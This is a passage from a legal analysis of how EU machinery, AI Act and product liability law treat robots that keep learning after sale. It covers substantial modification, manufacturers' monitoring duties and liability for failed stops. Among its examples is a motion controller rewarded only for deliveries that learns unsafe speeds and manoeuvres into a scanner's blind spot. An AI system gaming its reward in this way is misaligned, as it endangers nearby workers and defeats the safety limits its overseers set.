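| Motion controller that keeps learning and has to carry out the stop | Yes | Yes, under Part A | Yes |

The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" therefore affects whether the future AI requirements apply, as well as who assesses the machine. On the narrow reading, a robot maker that builds in its own frozen detector avoids both the notified body and all of those requirements.

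The result is less satisfactory for the motion controller without a speed limiter. The AI Act's definition covers it because its failure can injure someone. But a manufacturer that overlooks the controller's safety function will not place it in Part A, and so will not apply the requirements on risk management, feedback loops and monitoring.

Whether a controller is high-risk can depend on whether the list covers the whole machine or only certain systems inside it. Part B lists some hand-fed metal presses as complete machines, so a learned controller that sets the stroke of such a press is high-risk if its failure could crush a hand. An equally dangerous controller in a warehouse robot may not be high-risk, because the list covers only certain systems inside the robot.

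Some robots contain both a detector that keeps learning and a separate motion controller. The entry on embedded systems is limited to the systems themselves, so it is better read as covering only the detector. It can also be argued that the detector makes the whole robot a product that requires third-party assessment, which would make the dangerous motion controller high-risk too.

### From January 2027 to August 2028

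The Machinery Regulation may apply for a little over eighteen months without the additional AI requirements. Ståhl and Romani blame this gap on the removal of machinery from the AI Act's high-risk regime, and call it a two-year limbo because they count from the amendment.

Machinery would have faced the same delay if it had stayed in Section A. The amendment that moved it to Section B also postponed the start of the AI Act's requirements for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, for lifts and toys as well as machinery. Even under the original timetable, the Machinery Regulation would have applied for more than six months before those requirements did.

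Annex III of the Machinery Regulation bans hazardous changes during learning, confines self-evolving machines to their defined task and space, and requires them to record data on safety decisions. Ståhl and Romani therefore also go too far in writing that the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They give the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, so that the driver has to brake. From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer that sells such a forklift must still ensure that its protective devices work.

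The manufacturer will not have to follow the AI Act's rules on representative training data, thresholds set before testing, continuous monitoring and incident reports. Ahmadi and Haas advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards appear, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Careful manufacturers will therefore do much of what the AI Act would have required, but others can wait for the harmonised standards.

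Robots sold during this period will probably stay in use for years without meeting the later requirements, because product law generally applies the rules in force when each unit reaches the market. For units sold afterwards, the move to machinery law may make the rules stricter. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, once a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can keep selling units of the same unchanged design without meeting the requirements. That exemption applies only to the AI Act, so unless the Commission writes a similar one into the delegated acts, every robot sold after those acts take effect will have to comply, even if its design dates from 2026.

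### Was the move justified?

Legislators changed how the AI Act applies to machinery mainly to avoid overlap with EU machinery law and to take account of the specific nature of machinery. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not eliminating them. In principle, a manufacturer will not need separate assessments for its AI component and the complete machine.

That benefit is smaller than it sounds because, as Ståhl and Romani point out, the AI Act already allowed a single assessment. Industry had a better argument for products in Part B. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the maker of a learned safety sensor could have assessed it alone under Article 43(3) only by following standards that covered all the machinery and AI requirements. With most of the AI standards missing, the maker would have needed a notified body. But moving machinery out of Section A may only postpone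 this problem, because once the Commission adds the AI requirements to Annex III, manufacturers will need machinery standards that cover those too.

Sector expertise is a stronger reason. The AI Act's requirements have to suit software that ranks job applicants as well as software that stops a robot. Machinery specialists are better placed to decide what a "safe state" is for a press, a mobile robot or a machine that falls over when it loses power.

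The unions worry that the replacement will be late or weak, and they have seen requests for delay before. Some industry representatives wanted to postpone notified-body checks on machinery that uses AI, and to apply the rules on corruption and control systems only from 11 December 2027. According to IBF Solutions, they argued that the unsettled meaning of the entries on self-evolving systems made it hard to choose a design. ETUC replied that postponing the checks would create more uncertainty and probably lead to non-compliant machines. It also argued that notified bodies could obtain accreditation without harmonised standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* reports.

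Consumers have fewer protections than workers. The owner of a robotic mower with a learned blade stop has no employer to inspect it and no safety representative to complain to. Article 110 of the AI Act lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, and the amendment added it to the articles that apply to Section B products. But Article 110 is of almost no use for machinery, because the Act now contains hardly any duties that a mower's manufacturer could breach.

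For products that remain in Section A, the amended Article 2(13) lets the Commission exempt them from individual AI Act duties where the product's own law already provides equivalent protection. For machinery, the legislators removed the duties before equivalent protection existed. They could have taken less risk by letting the Commission's machinery specialists write the new requirements and keeping the AI Act as a fallback until those requirements applied.

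## Who must keep the machine safe after it has been sold and has changed?

The manufacturer normally remains responsible, even for a machine that has changed itself. Anyone else who makes a "substantial modification" takes over the manufacturer's duties, but the definition is so narrow that many dangerous software changes fall outside it. Employers must also keep machines safe for their workers, though they usually know the least about what a controller has learned.

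### Does the manufacturer have to watch the machine?

Article 10 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a machine that it has reason to believe does not conform. Withdrawal keeps unsold units from reaching customers, while a recall gets units back from users. If the machine presents a risk, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities in every Member State where it supplied the machine, giving details of the fault and the correction. For a robot with a data connection, the correction might be an update that restores the original parameters and switches off learning.

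The manufacturer of a robot that learns usually cannot defend it by arguing that it conformed when it left the factory. Article 10 requires conformity at that point, but Annex III requires a design that prevents hazardous changes during learning, so a detector that becomes dangerous in ordinary use was inadequately designed from the start. The defence is stronger if someone interfered with the detector in a way that nobody could have foreseen.

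Article 10 does not expressly require manufacturers to monitor machines in use. Its closest requirements are to test samples of machines already on the market, "when deemed appropriate" given the risks, and to keep a register of complaints if necessary. Sample testing works well for production faults, because units from one batch are much alike, but poorly for robots that each learn separately. If 5% of a large fleet have become dangerous, a random sample of ten will miss all of them about 60% of the time. The manufacturer would have to test nearly 60 robots for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing new robots from its own stock would not show what the robots in use have learned.

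A manufacturer's "reason to believe" also depends on what it knows. One that receives stopping data from a thousand robots must act when the data show late stops, while one that collects no data may have no reason to act until somebody complains. Annex III requires self-evolving safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep the data for a year, but this is only so that authorities can check conformity, and the manufacturer is not required to read the data.

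There is still a good argument that a manufacturer must monitor some machines. If it can't show before sale that a detector will stay safe while learning, it needs another protective measure, and monitoring is an obvious one. Without such proof or another measure, it has no sound basis for declaring that the machine conforms. This duty would come from Annex III and the risk assessment, so it would apply only where the design depends on monitoring. The Commission is due to add an explicit monitoring requirement by August 2028.

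### The definition of a substantial modification

A change to a machine is a substantial modification only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens by physical or digital means after the machine is first sold or used.
- The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to alter the existing safety control system, or it requires additional protective measures for stability or mechanical strength.

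A change in a model's parameters is clearly a digital change. It is harder to decide whether the manufacturer foresaw it, because a manufacturer can foresee a change that it does not want. If the manufacturer's risk assessment mentions that the detector may drift, the drift is not a substantial modification. Likewise, a customer who retrains the detector by following the manual does not become the manufacturer.

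This might tempt a manufacturer to foresee as little as possible, but its risk assessment must still cover foreseeable hazards. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the foresight must be. A manufacturer that only warns in the manual that "performance may change over time" has hardly foreseen that a robot could drive at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s.

The condition on increased risk has no rule for changes that help in one way and harm in another. For example, an update might make the warehouse robot better at recognising kneeling workers but add 0.2 s to its decision time. At 1.5 m/s, the robot would then need 1.16 m to stop instead of 0.86 m. That increases an existing risk even if the update prevents more accidents than it causes.

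The last condition excludes more software changes than any other. Suppose the robot's controller has learned to drive at 2.0 m/s. The robot now takes 1.2 s and 1.40 m to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.92 m in that time, so the scanner must detect people from about 3.3 m away. If the existing scanner can reliably detect people 4 m away, a technician only has to lengthen its protective field. The robot needs no new device, so the change cannot be a substantial modification. If the scanner's range is 3 m, the same learned behaviour can lead to a substantial modification, because the robot needs another scanner and probably changes to its safety controller.

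It makes more sense to treat a software change as permanent and ask what the changed machine needs. Almost any software change can be undone, so if neither robot needed a new scanner because the manufacturer could restore the old speed, hardly any software change would qualify, and the reference to digital means would have little effect. Even when the change is treated as permanent, a detector that has begun to miss people may need only better training images, which are neither a guard nor a protective device.

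The condition on stability is broader because it covers any "additional protective measures". If the controller learns to take corners so fast that a loaded robot could tip over, a new limit on cornering speed might meet the condition.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines "substantial modification" differently. Under that Act, a change can be substantial if it affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the product's intended purpose, whether or not the product needs a new guard. A model update may therefore be a substantial modification under one law but not the other. The Commission's non-binding guidance on the Act, published in July 2026, covers this test, according to MLex's *Manufacturers, software developers, others receive EU Cyber Resilience Act guidance* (2026).

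### How someone else becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. That person must assess the modified machine, with a notified body if Annex I requires one, and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine conforms. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in a production line, the duties cover only that machine. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use, for example by retraining a robotic mower, are exempt.

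The original manufacturer probably remains responsible for faults that the machine had before it was modified, despite the words "sole responsibility". The modifier may struggle to assess a model that somebody else trained. The original manufacturer must keep its technical documentation available to the authorities, but Article 10 does not require it to share that documentation with a modifier.

Article 17 sets a lower threshold for importers and distributors. They become manufacturers if they sell a machine under their own name or modify it in such a way that compliance "might be affected". A distributor that retrains a person detector before delivery could easily meet this test. An employer that does the same retraining after delivery becomes a manufacturer only if the change is a substantial modification. This difference makes some sense, because a distributor's change may reach many customers.

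### Four ways a learned controller can change

| Change | Who carries it out? | Who then has the manufacturer's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the manufacturer planned | Nobody, or the manufacturer | The original manufacturer |
| Learning that drifts past the plan | Probably nobody | The original manufacturer |
| Retraining by an employer | The employer | The employer if the modification is substantial, otherwise the original manufacturer |
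| Remote update that the robot maker did not approve | The model supplier | The supplier if the modification is substantial, otherwise the robot maker |

Planned learning can never be a substantial modification, however dangerous it turns out to be, so the manufacturer needs a plan with limits that someone can check. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, suggest how to define such limits. They treat the certified condition of a machine as a region *B* and measure how far its current state *S(t)* lies from the nearest point in that region:

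Δ(*t*) = inf ‖*S(t)* − *b*‖, over all *b* in *B*

If the region covers speeds up to 1.5 m/s, a robot travelling at 1.4 m/s has a distance of zero, and one travelling at 2.0 m/s has a distance of 0.5 m/s. For systems that keep learning, Eide and Holt would measure the distance from a set of changes that a certifier has approved in advance. They would also judge a machine by its worst confirmed behaviour instead of its average, so a detector that recognises nearly everyone but always misses kneeling workers would be judged by those misses. If the warehouse changes and the robot does not, they call for a new certification or revised operating limits, because the old certificate no longer describes the conditions.

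Eide and Holt concede that nobody can measure this distance directly as a single number, so a company would monitor a set of indirect signs. Speed is easy to monitor, but a detector's miss rate is much harder because the robot has no record of the people it failed to detect. The proposal has no legal force, but a manufacturer that wrote down such limits could more easily show which changes it had planned.

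If the robot's learning goes beyond what was planned, it is hard to say who carried out the modification. Article 18 applies to a "natural or legal person", and a robot is neither. The workers who press the release button do not know that they are retraining the detector, and their employer may not know either, so it would be a stretch to say that they carried out a modification. The manufacturer is a better candidate, since it designed the learning process and sold the robot with it switched on. The manufacturer would then need a new conformity assessment for a change it might not know about.

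On the simpler view, nobody carried out the modification, so Article 18 does not apply and the original manufacturer keeps its duties under Article 10. The manufacturer is responsible on either view. The manufacturer's best counterargument would be that the employer made a choice, for example by leaving learning on after the manual said to switch it off. But a manufacturer can easily predict that some customers will ignore such an instruction, and it could have designed the machine to stop learning automatically.

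Retraining is different because a person clearly does it. Suppose an employer retrains the detector on its own images to reduce false alarms from plastic wrap, and the detector then misses kneeling workers. The employer has probably become the robot's manufacturer if the robot now needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controller, but not if retraining the detector on better images would solve the problem, even though workers are in the same danger until that is done.

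In that second case, the original manufacturer can argue that the robot conformed when sold and that someone else made it non-compliant. This argument is weak if anyone with a laptop could retrain the detector, because Annex III prohibits hazardous changes to settings or rules by operators as well as by the machine. It is stronger if the employer had to break through access controls. The Machinery Regulation may then require no one to correct the robot, which leaves only worker-protection law.

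A remote update can change thousands of robots at once. If the robot maker tested and released the update, it planned the change and remains responsible. If the supplier of the vision model sent the update without asking the robot maker, the supplier made the change by digital means. If the change also meets the other conditions, the supplier would become the robots' manufacturer. Responsibility is less clear if the robot maker agreed by contract to accept automatic updates, because it arguably foresaw them even though it didn't know what they would contain. The robot maker can avoid this problem by letting its robots install only versions it has approved.

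### Model suppliers and integrators

A company that sells a person detector as a separate safety component has the Article 10 duties for that component, including the duty to correct it after sale. The Regulation exempts spare parts that the machine's original manufacturer supplies to replace identical safety components. A new version of a model is not identical to the old one, so it does not qualify for this exemption. The Regulation leaves open whether every new version is a new safety component that needs its own assessment.

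A supplier whose model only moves the robot has no duties under the Regulation unless it carries out a substantial modification, even if the model drives the robot too fast for the scanner. Article 19 requires companies to name their suppliers to the authorities, but only for products that the Regulation covers, and this model is not one. An authority can still use its general power to ask about the supply chain, and can then order the robot maker to correct the robot. The robot maker may be unable to do so without the supplier's help, and the AI Act's duties on suppliers no longer cover machinery. The robot maker therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to help, or a design that stays safe whatever the model does.

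The integrator counts as the manufacturer of a production line, so its duties after sale cover the whole line, including hazards that no single machine creates. For example, a conveyor's learned controller might speed up the belt to match a robot arm that has learned to work faster. If the arm then makes a protective stop, boxes could fall off the end of the conveyor onto someone. This could happen while both machines are within their own limits, and only the integrator had to assess them together.

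The maker of a bare robot arm remains responsible for it after an integrator builds it into a line. Article 11 requires the maker to correct, withdraw or recall an arm that does not meet the relevant requirements, much as Article 10 does for complete machines. But the maker may never hear about the problem if the integrator deals with the customer. If a small integrator goes out of business, the employer may have a line that no manufacturer is maintaining.

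### What the employer must do

Employers must follow national worker-protection laws that implement Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's framework law on health and safety at work, and Directive 2009/104/EC, on work equipment. These national laws may be stricter than the directives.

Under Directive 2009/104/EC, the employer must provide equipment that is suitable and safe for the work, and must maintain it so that it keeps meeting the relevant product rules throughout its working life. This lifelong duty is more explicit than anything in Article 10. The employer therefore has the clearest duty to keep a learning robot safe, although the manufacturer is far more likely to understand how it learns.

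The directive also requires inspections by competent people. If the equipment's safety depends on how it was installed, it must be inspected before first use. Equipment that could deteriorate dangerously needs periodic inspections, and special ones after exceptional events such as accidents or modification work. A model update fits "modification work" fairly well. Periodic inspections suit continuous learning better, because it can make a detector deteriorate but is not an exceptional event. However, these inspections, like daily tests with a dummy, are unlikely to reveal a small rise in the detector's miss rate.

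Directive 89/391/EEC requires the employer to assess risks and adjust its safety measures as circumstances change. If workers face serious and imminent danger, the employer must enable them to stop work and leave, and normally must not ask them to resume while the danger continues. An employer that learns that the robot has stopped late several times should take it out of service until someone has found the cause, because employers must not provide unsafe equipment.

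Workers must report serious dangers and gaps in protection to their employer. Neither directive requires the employer to pass such a report on to the manufacturer, so the company best able to correct the detector may never receive it. National law or the purchase contract can require the employer to pass it on.

### Enforcement and penalties

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Market Surveillance Regulation, lets national authorities demand access to a product's software, inspect companies without notice, buy products under a false identity and take them apart. A robot bought this way has not yet learned anything from a customer, so it may pass every test even if older units have become dangerous.

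An authority has to examine robots in use to find those units. The Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities enter the premises of companies that have duties under product law, but a warehouse company that only uses the robot has no such duties. The authority may therefore need other national powers or help from the labour inspectorate.

Member States had until October 2026 to notify the Commission of their penalties for breaches of the Machinery Regulation. The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and can include criminal penalties for serious breaches. The Regulation does not set EU-wide amounts for fines, so a manufacturer that ignores reports of its machines stopping too late may face a much higher fine in one country than in another.

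The risk of detection is probably low everywhere. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023. At the 2024 rate, a country of 10 million people would check about 1,000 products a year, of many kinds. The European Commission told its machinery experts in April 2026 that the authorities had too few resources.

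Industry is dissatisfied too. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, says the surveillance system is "still not working as it should". Rhein-Zeitung's *Unsichere Maschinen aus China* (2026) reports that the German machine builders' association VDMA has called for import bans on unsafe machines from China. Both groups represent companies that compete with importers, but their complaint matches the Commission's own assessment. Ashton also cites Orgalim's view that national authorities concentrate on consumer products, which would leave industrial robots with even less attention than the overall figures suggest.

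### The planned European Product Act

*EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to propose a European Product Act on 6 October 2026, and that the draft would introduce a fee on products entering the EU and give customs authorities new digital tools. *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (Euronews, 2026) adds that the draft would centralise enforcement and make online marketplaces liable. In October, TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, called for an EU product safety agency. Parliament and the Council must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so the current rules will almost certainly still apply when the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027.

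The draft mainly targets the many parcels that consumers order online, which have little to do with a warehouse robot that changes after a lawful sale. An EU authority could help more if it also checked products for business use, as Orgalim proposes. The Commission's 2022 evaluation of the general framework for product law, which Ashton summarises, is more relevant. It found that the framework focuses on when a product first reaches the market, and that compliance may need to be reassessed later, for instance after a repair. The evaluation concerned recycling and reuse, but a robot that keeps learning needs later assessments for the same reason.

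A "digital product passport", an electronic record linked to each product, might help authorities follow such changes. At the April meeting, the European Commission described it as a store of information that could in theory include a machine's technical file. If the passport also listed each version of a robot's model, an inspector could at least check whether the robot still ran the software its manufacturer had assessed. The version number would not show what a robot had learned by itself between updates.

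## Who is liable when a stop function fails and someone is hurt?

The robot's manufacturer is liable in most cases, however careful it was. The company that trained the controller can also be liable, even if it has no duties under machinery law. The employer usually isn't liable under the Product Liability Directive, and in some countries its injured workers have almost no right to sue it.

The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, which means that an injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. Suppose a manufacturer sells a warehouse robot in February 2027. In 2029 the robot fails to stop, breaks an employee's leg, runs over a self-employed delivery driver's foot and crushes the driver's phone.

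### What the two victims can claim

Both can claim for their injuries, including lost income and medical costs. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised, while compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The driver can also claim for the phone if it was partly for private use, but not for any work files on it. If the robot had dented the driver's van, the Directive would not cover the repair if the driver used the van only for work.

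The European Union justifies this exclusion by the Directive's aim of protecting natural persons, but that hardly explains why it should apply to a self-employed driver, who is a natural person. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, called the result absurd in an expert statement to the German parliament in April 2026. After a road accident caused by a defective product, the owner of a private car can rely on the Directive, but the owner of a delivery van cannot. Wagner traces the rule to the consumer-law origins of the 1985 directive and considers it outdated. A better defence is that businesses can insure their property or settle the risk by contract, but the driver has no contract with the robot's manufacturer.

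Small claims are now easier to bring because the old €500 deductible for property damage no longer applies, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Member States also may not cap a company's liability.

Software is a product whether it runs on the robot, in the cloud or as a subscription service, but information and "mere source code" are not. Product liability therefore covers the trained controller but not a published description of a training method. An online service, such as one that supplies the map of closed areas, can count as a component of the robot if the robot cannot perform one of its functions without it. Internet access does not count as a component, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may be defective.

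### When is the robot defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the employee or the manufacturer expected. They must consider all the circumstances, including several listed in the Directive that are directly relevant to a learned controller.

One factor is how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. Under the European Union's recitals, people may legitimately expect a product's software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide interpretation but create no liability by themselves, so the employee must still establish a defect. Even so, the manufacturer would struggle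 to defend itself by arguing that it did not expect the robot to drive at 2.0 m/s.

This factor does not apply to a frozen detector, because it no longer learns, but the general test still applies. If a frozen detector fails to detect a kneeling worker, a court can find it defective without deciding what "self-evolving behaviour" means. The dispute over that term, which determines who assesses the detector before sale, therefore matters much less after an accident.

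Mandatory safety requirements also help determine whether the robot was defective. If the controller ignored a stop command, the robot breached Annex III to the Machinery Regulation and so lacked the safety required by law. Wagner sees a contradiction in how the Directive treats such a product, because it is defective under Article 7 but only presumed defective under Article 10, which the manufacturer can rebut. He expects the EU's Court of Justice to have to resolve this. Proving compliance helps a manufacturer less than proving a breach helps the injured person, because a robot can meet every specific requirement and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

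For products "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", the Directive also requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. A person detector sold as a separate safety component fits this description well, but the robot does not because its purpose is to carry boxes.

A detector that misses a person is not necessarily defective. The maker of one that misses one person in 100,000 could argue that no safeguard is perfect, and that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The injured employee could answer that a conventional laser scanner would have stopped the robot, and that the manufacturer replaced it only to avoid needless stops. The employee's argument seems stronger, because a court may consider the comparison with a better product along with everything else, as long as it does not rely on that comparison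 alone.

Warnings do little to protect the manufacturer. A notice that the detector may miss kneeling people cannot make an otherwise defective robot safe, and under the recitals a machine user's lapse of concentration counts as foreseeable. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This reasoning fits robots with frozen models, because every copy makes the same mistakes. Robots that have each learned separately may behave differently despite sharing a design, so the reasoning applies to them only if the defect lies in how they learn.

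### The companies that can be liable

| Company | When it can be liable | Its most useful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker or integrator | The robot is defective, whether through its own design or through a component it integrated | The defect arose later, outside its control |
| Developer of the detector or motion controller | Its software is defective and made the robot defective | The defect comes from the robot maker's design or instructions |
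| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | The robot was not defective when sold, unless the manufacturer still controlled the software at fault |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor names neither one nor its own supplier within a month | It names one in time |
| Company that substantially modifies the robot | It acts outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the robot or puts it into service | The defect is in a part that the modification did not affect |

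If a manufacturer outside the EU has neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, a company that stores and dispatches its products can be liable instead. A company counts as the manufacturer if it puts its own brand on somebody else's robot or, as under machinery law, builds a robot for its own use.

Product liability law differs most from machinery law in how it treats software developers. Even a motion controller with no safety function is a component under the Product Liability Directive, and its developer is liable if a defect in the controller made the robot defective.

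Whether the developer can avoid liability depends largely on what the robot maker ordered. If the robot maker asked for as many deliveries per hour as possible and promised to limit the speed itself, the missing speed limiter is a fault in the robot's design, which gives the developer a defence. If the order specified a maximum of 1.5 m/s and the controller let the robot exceed it, that defence probably fails. Both companies therefore have good reason to keep the written specification.

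The exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects only its developer. A robot maker that builds such software into its product is liable for it and cannot pursue the developer.

### How long the manufacturer stays in control

Under the old law, liability depended on the product's condition when the manufacturer put it into circulation. The new Directive also covers the product's condition after that, for as long as it remains within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates, either itself or through another company. It also has control over components and modifications that it authorises or consents to.

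A connected warehouse robot will therefore usually remain within its maker's control for years. However, the maker does not consent to another company's component merely by providing a socket for such devices or recommending certain brands. If the warehouse company plugs in a third-party gripper model without asking, the maker has not consented to it just because the interface allowed it.

Under Annex III, it must always be possible to correct a self-evolving machine, so a learning robot that nobody can correct is likely to be defective from the start. Manufacturers of such robots would therefore be worse off giving up the ability to send updates, though some may be tempted to do so because of the definition.

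### Can the manufacturer blame what happened after sale?

A manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. This can be a strong defence for a mechanical part, for example if the warehouse company fitted the wrong brake pads to the robot in 2028.

A manufacturer cannot use the defence for a defect caused by software, an update or a related service within its control. The recitals include machine-learning algorithms. If the robot's detector has learned from its release button to ignore people, the manufacturer cannot rely on the robot's good condition in February 2027. Even without this rule, the argument would be as weak as it is under the Machinery Regulation, because the design was inadequate from the start.

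Similarly, a manufacturer in control of the robot cannot use the defence if the defect is the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety", although the Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates. The recitals discuss this mainly for cybersecurity, but Article 11 has no such limit, so it should also cover an update that restores a detector's original parameters.

If the manufacturer offers the update and the warehouse company doesn't install it, the manufacturer's liability depends on when the defect arose. A detector that missed kneeling workers when it was sold was already defective, and the company's failure to install the update does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured employee. If the danger appeared only later, for example because someone discovered a way to tamper with the robot remotely, the manufacturer can argue that installation was beyond its control.

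The manufacturer's defence is strongest if the employer broke through access controls and retrained the detector on its own images, because the resulting defect then arose after sale. The injured employee might reply that the manufacturer still had control because it could still send updates, and the definition in Article 4 can be read that way. But the recitals describe software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it, authorised it or consented to its supply, and the manufacturer did none of these for the employer's version. A court would probably follow the recitals, unless the manufacturer knew of the retraining and did nothing.

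A certificate from a notified body is not a defence. The Directive exempts a manufacturer if complying with the law caused the defect, but that exemption does not apply here because no law required this robot to learn.

### Behaviour that nobody could have discovered

The most disputed defence is the development risk defence, under which a company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance.

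For a learned controller, the outcome depends on how the court describes the defect, much as the duties under Annex III depend on how the hazard is described. The better description is that the robot lets a controller rewarded only for deliveries determine its speed without a separate limit, because the Directive concerns the defect in the product rather than the particular manoeuvre that hurt someone. That defect was easy to discover, since engineers have known for years that such a controller may learn unsafe ways to make more deliveries. This holds even if nobody could have predicted the exact manoeuvre that took the robot into its scanner's blind spot.

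In its statement to parliament, the German consumer federation vzbv distinguishes a development risk, where nobody can recognise the danger, from a "development gap", where people know of the danger but not how to prevent it. If a detector may drift in ways its maker cannot rule out, that is a development gap, and the development risk defence does not cover it.

The defence weakens further over time because it refers to knowledge at the time of sale "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". On the most natural reading, a manufacturer that could have discovered the problem in 2028 from its fleet's stopping data cannot rely on the state of scientific knowledge in 2027.

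Wagner considers the defence extremely narrow and knows of no German manufacturer that has used it successfully in 40 years. German courts have also refused it for manufacturing defects, where a single unit departs from its design. But Wagner's record comes almost entirely from products that did not learn, so it cannot show how courts will treat those that do. vzbv is more concerned, citing a 2019 report in which an expert group set up by the Commission expected companies to raise the defence more often as self-learning systems spread. It wants a compensation fund for people who lose their claim because of the defence.

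Member States may exclude the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it entirely, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by an international law firm. Luxembourg also excluded it under the 1985 directive. Hungary restricts it for medicines and Germany for genetically engineered products, but neither exception affects robots. A country that wants to keep an existing exclusion must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may introduce a new one only for reasons of public interest and for specific categories of product, which could conceivably include machines that keep learning.

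### When learning creates a new product

Under EU product liability law, a substantially modified product counts as a new product. According to the law's recitals, "the continuous learning of an AI system" can cause such a modification, and the modified product then counts as supplied or put into service when the change is made.

This will seldom happen with machinery, because the Directive adopts the Machinery Regulation's narrow definition of a substantial modification. The Directive's own, broader definition applies only where safety law sets no threshold.

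If learning does amount to a substantial modification, it mainly affects time limits. An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. Claims also expire ten years after the product reached the market, so for a robot sold in February 2027 they expire in February 2037, however long it stays in use. A substantial modification in 2034 would start a new ten-year period, ending in 2044. Likewise, a robot sold before the Directive applied could come under it if it is substantially modified afterwards.

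When a machine learns gradually, however, the date of modification is not obvious. Suppose a robot's controller slowly raises its speed from 1.5 m/s to 2.0 m/s. With the reaction time and braking rate used earlier and a scanner range of 3 m, the robot can stop in time for a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s until its own speed passes about 1.84 m/s. It needs a better scanner only beyond that point, so that is arguably when it is modified. A court could establish the date only if the robot had logged its speed.

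If the robot changes itself while the manufacturer remains in control, the manufacturer stays liable. An employer that substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. The wording leaves some doubt about an employer that modifies a robot only for its own use, because "putting into service" means the first use of a product that nobody has yet sold. Treating the modified robot as a new product, as the recitals do, removes most of that doubt.

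### One victim, several companies

If the robot maker and the model developer are both liable, they are liable jointly and severally. An employee with a loss of €200,000 can claim the whole amount from either company but cannot recover it twice. This matters most if one company is insolvent. The company that pays can claim a share from the other under national law.

The robot maker can give up that right by contract if the software supplier is a small or very small company, which roughly means one with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The waiver is meant to encourage software start-ups. It does not bind the employee, who can still sue the start-up for the full amount. No contract can exclude or limit liability to an injured person.

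A third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either, whether the third party is a hacker who exploits a weakness in the robot or an employer that ignored reports of late stops. The injured person's own fault can reduce liability, so a court might award less or nothing if the employee had taped over the scanner that morning. The employee's claim would normally be unaffected if a colleague had done it.

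### Why the employee may be unable to sue the employer

Workers' compensation or social security usually pays an injured employee first, and the Directive leaves these national schemes unchanged. Germany's statutory accident insurance covers treatment and replaces part of the lost income, whoever was at fault. In return, an employee can sue the employer for the injury only if the employer caused the accident intentionally or it happened on the way to or from work. French law restricts lawsuits in a similar way, but workers can obtain more compensation if the employer committed an "inexcusable fault", roughly by failing to act on a danger it should have known about.

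A German warehouse company that kept running a robot after it had stopped late several times would therefore probably not be liable to an employee the robot injured. The company could still face penalties under worker-protection law, and the accident insurer could recover its costs from the company if it was grossly negligent.

None of this protects the robot maker. The employee can claim from the maker whatever the accident insurance does not pay, including compensation for pain and suffering, which the German scheme does not cover. The insurer can also take over the employee's claim for the costs it has paid, so the maker may have to pay even if the employee never sues. The Directive expressly allows claims by those who acquire an injured person's rights in this way.

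It is less clear who pays for the employer's share of the blame. In Germany, if an employer is partly responsible but protected from claims, courts have traditionally reduced the other party's liability to its own share. Article 13 of the Directive appears to forbid this reduction for a defective robot, because a third party's conduct must not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer could reply that the same article does not affect national rules on contribution and recourse.

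The protection is also uncertain if the employer built or substantially modified the robot and so counts as its manufacturer. The Directive bars national law from excluding a manufacturer's liability, but it also leaves social insurance schemes in place and does not specify which rule prevails.

### Claims under national law and the old directive

People can still sue under national contract law or for negligence. The delivery driver, who is not an employee, can usually sue the warehouse company if it negligently kept a dangerous robot in use. The warehouse company can try to recover the value of its crushed parcels by suing the robot maker for negligence. Wagner notes that German negligence law has covered commercial property at least since a 1968 judgment about chickens. German courts also require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, a duty that the Machinery Regulation does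 not expressly impose.

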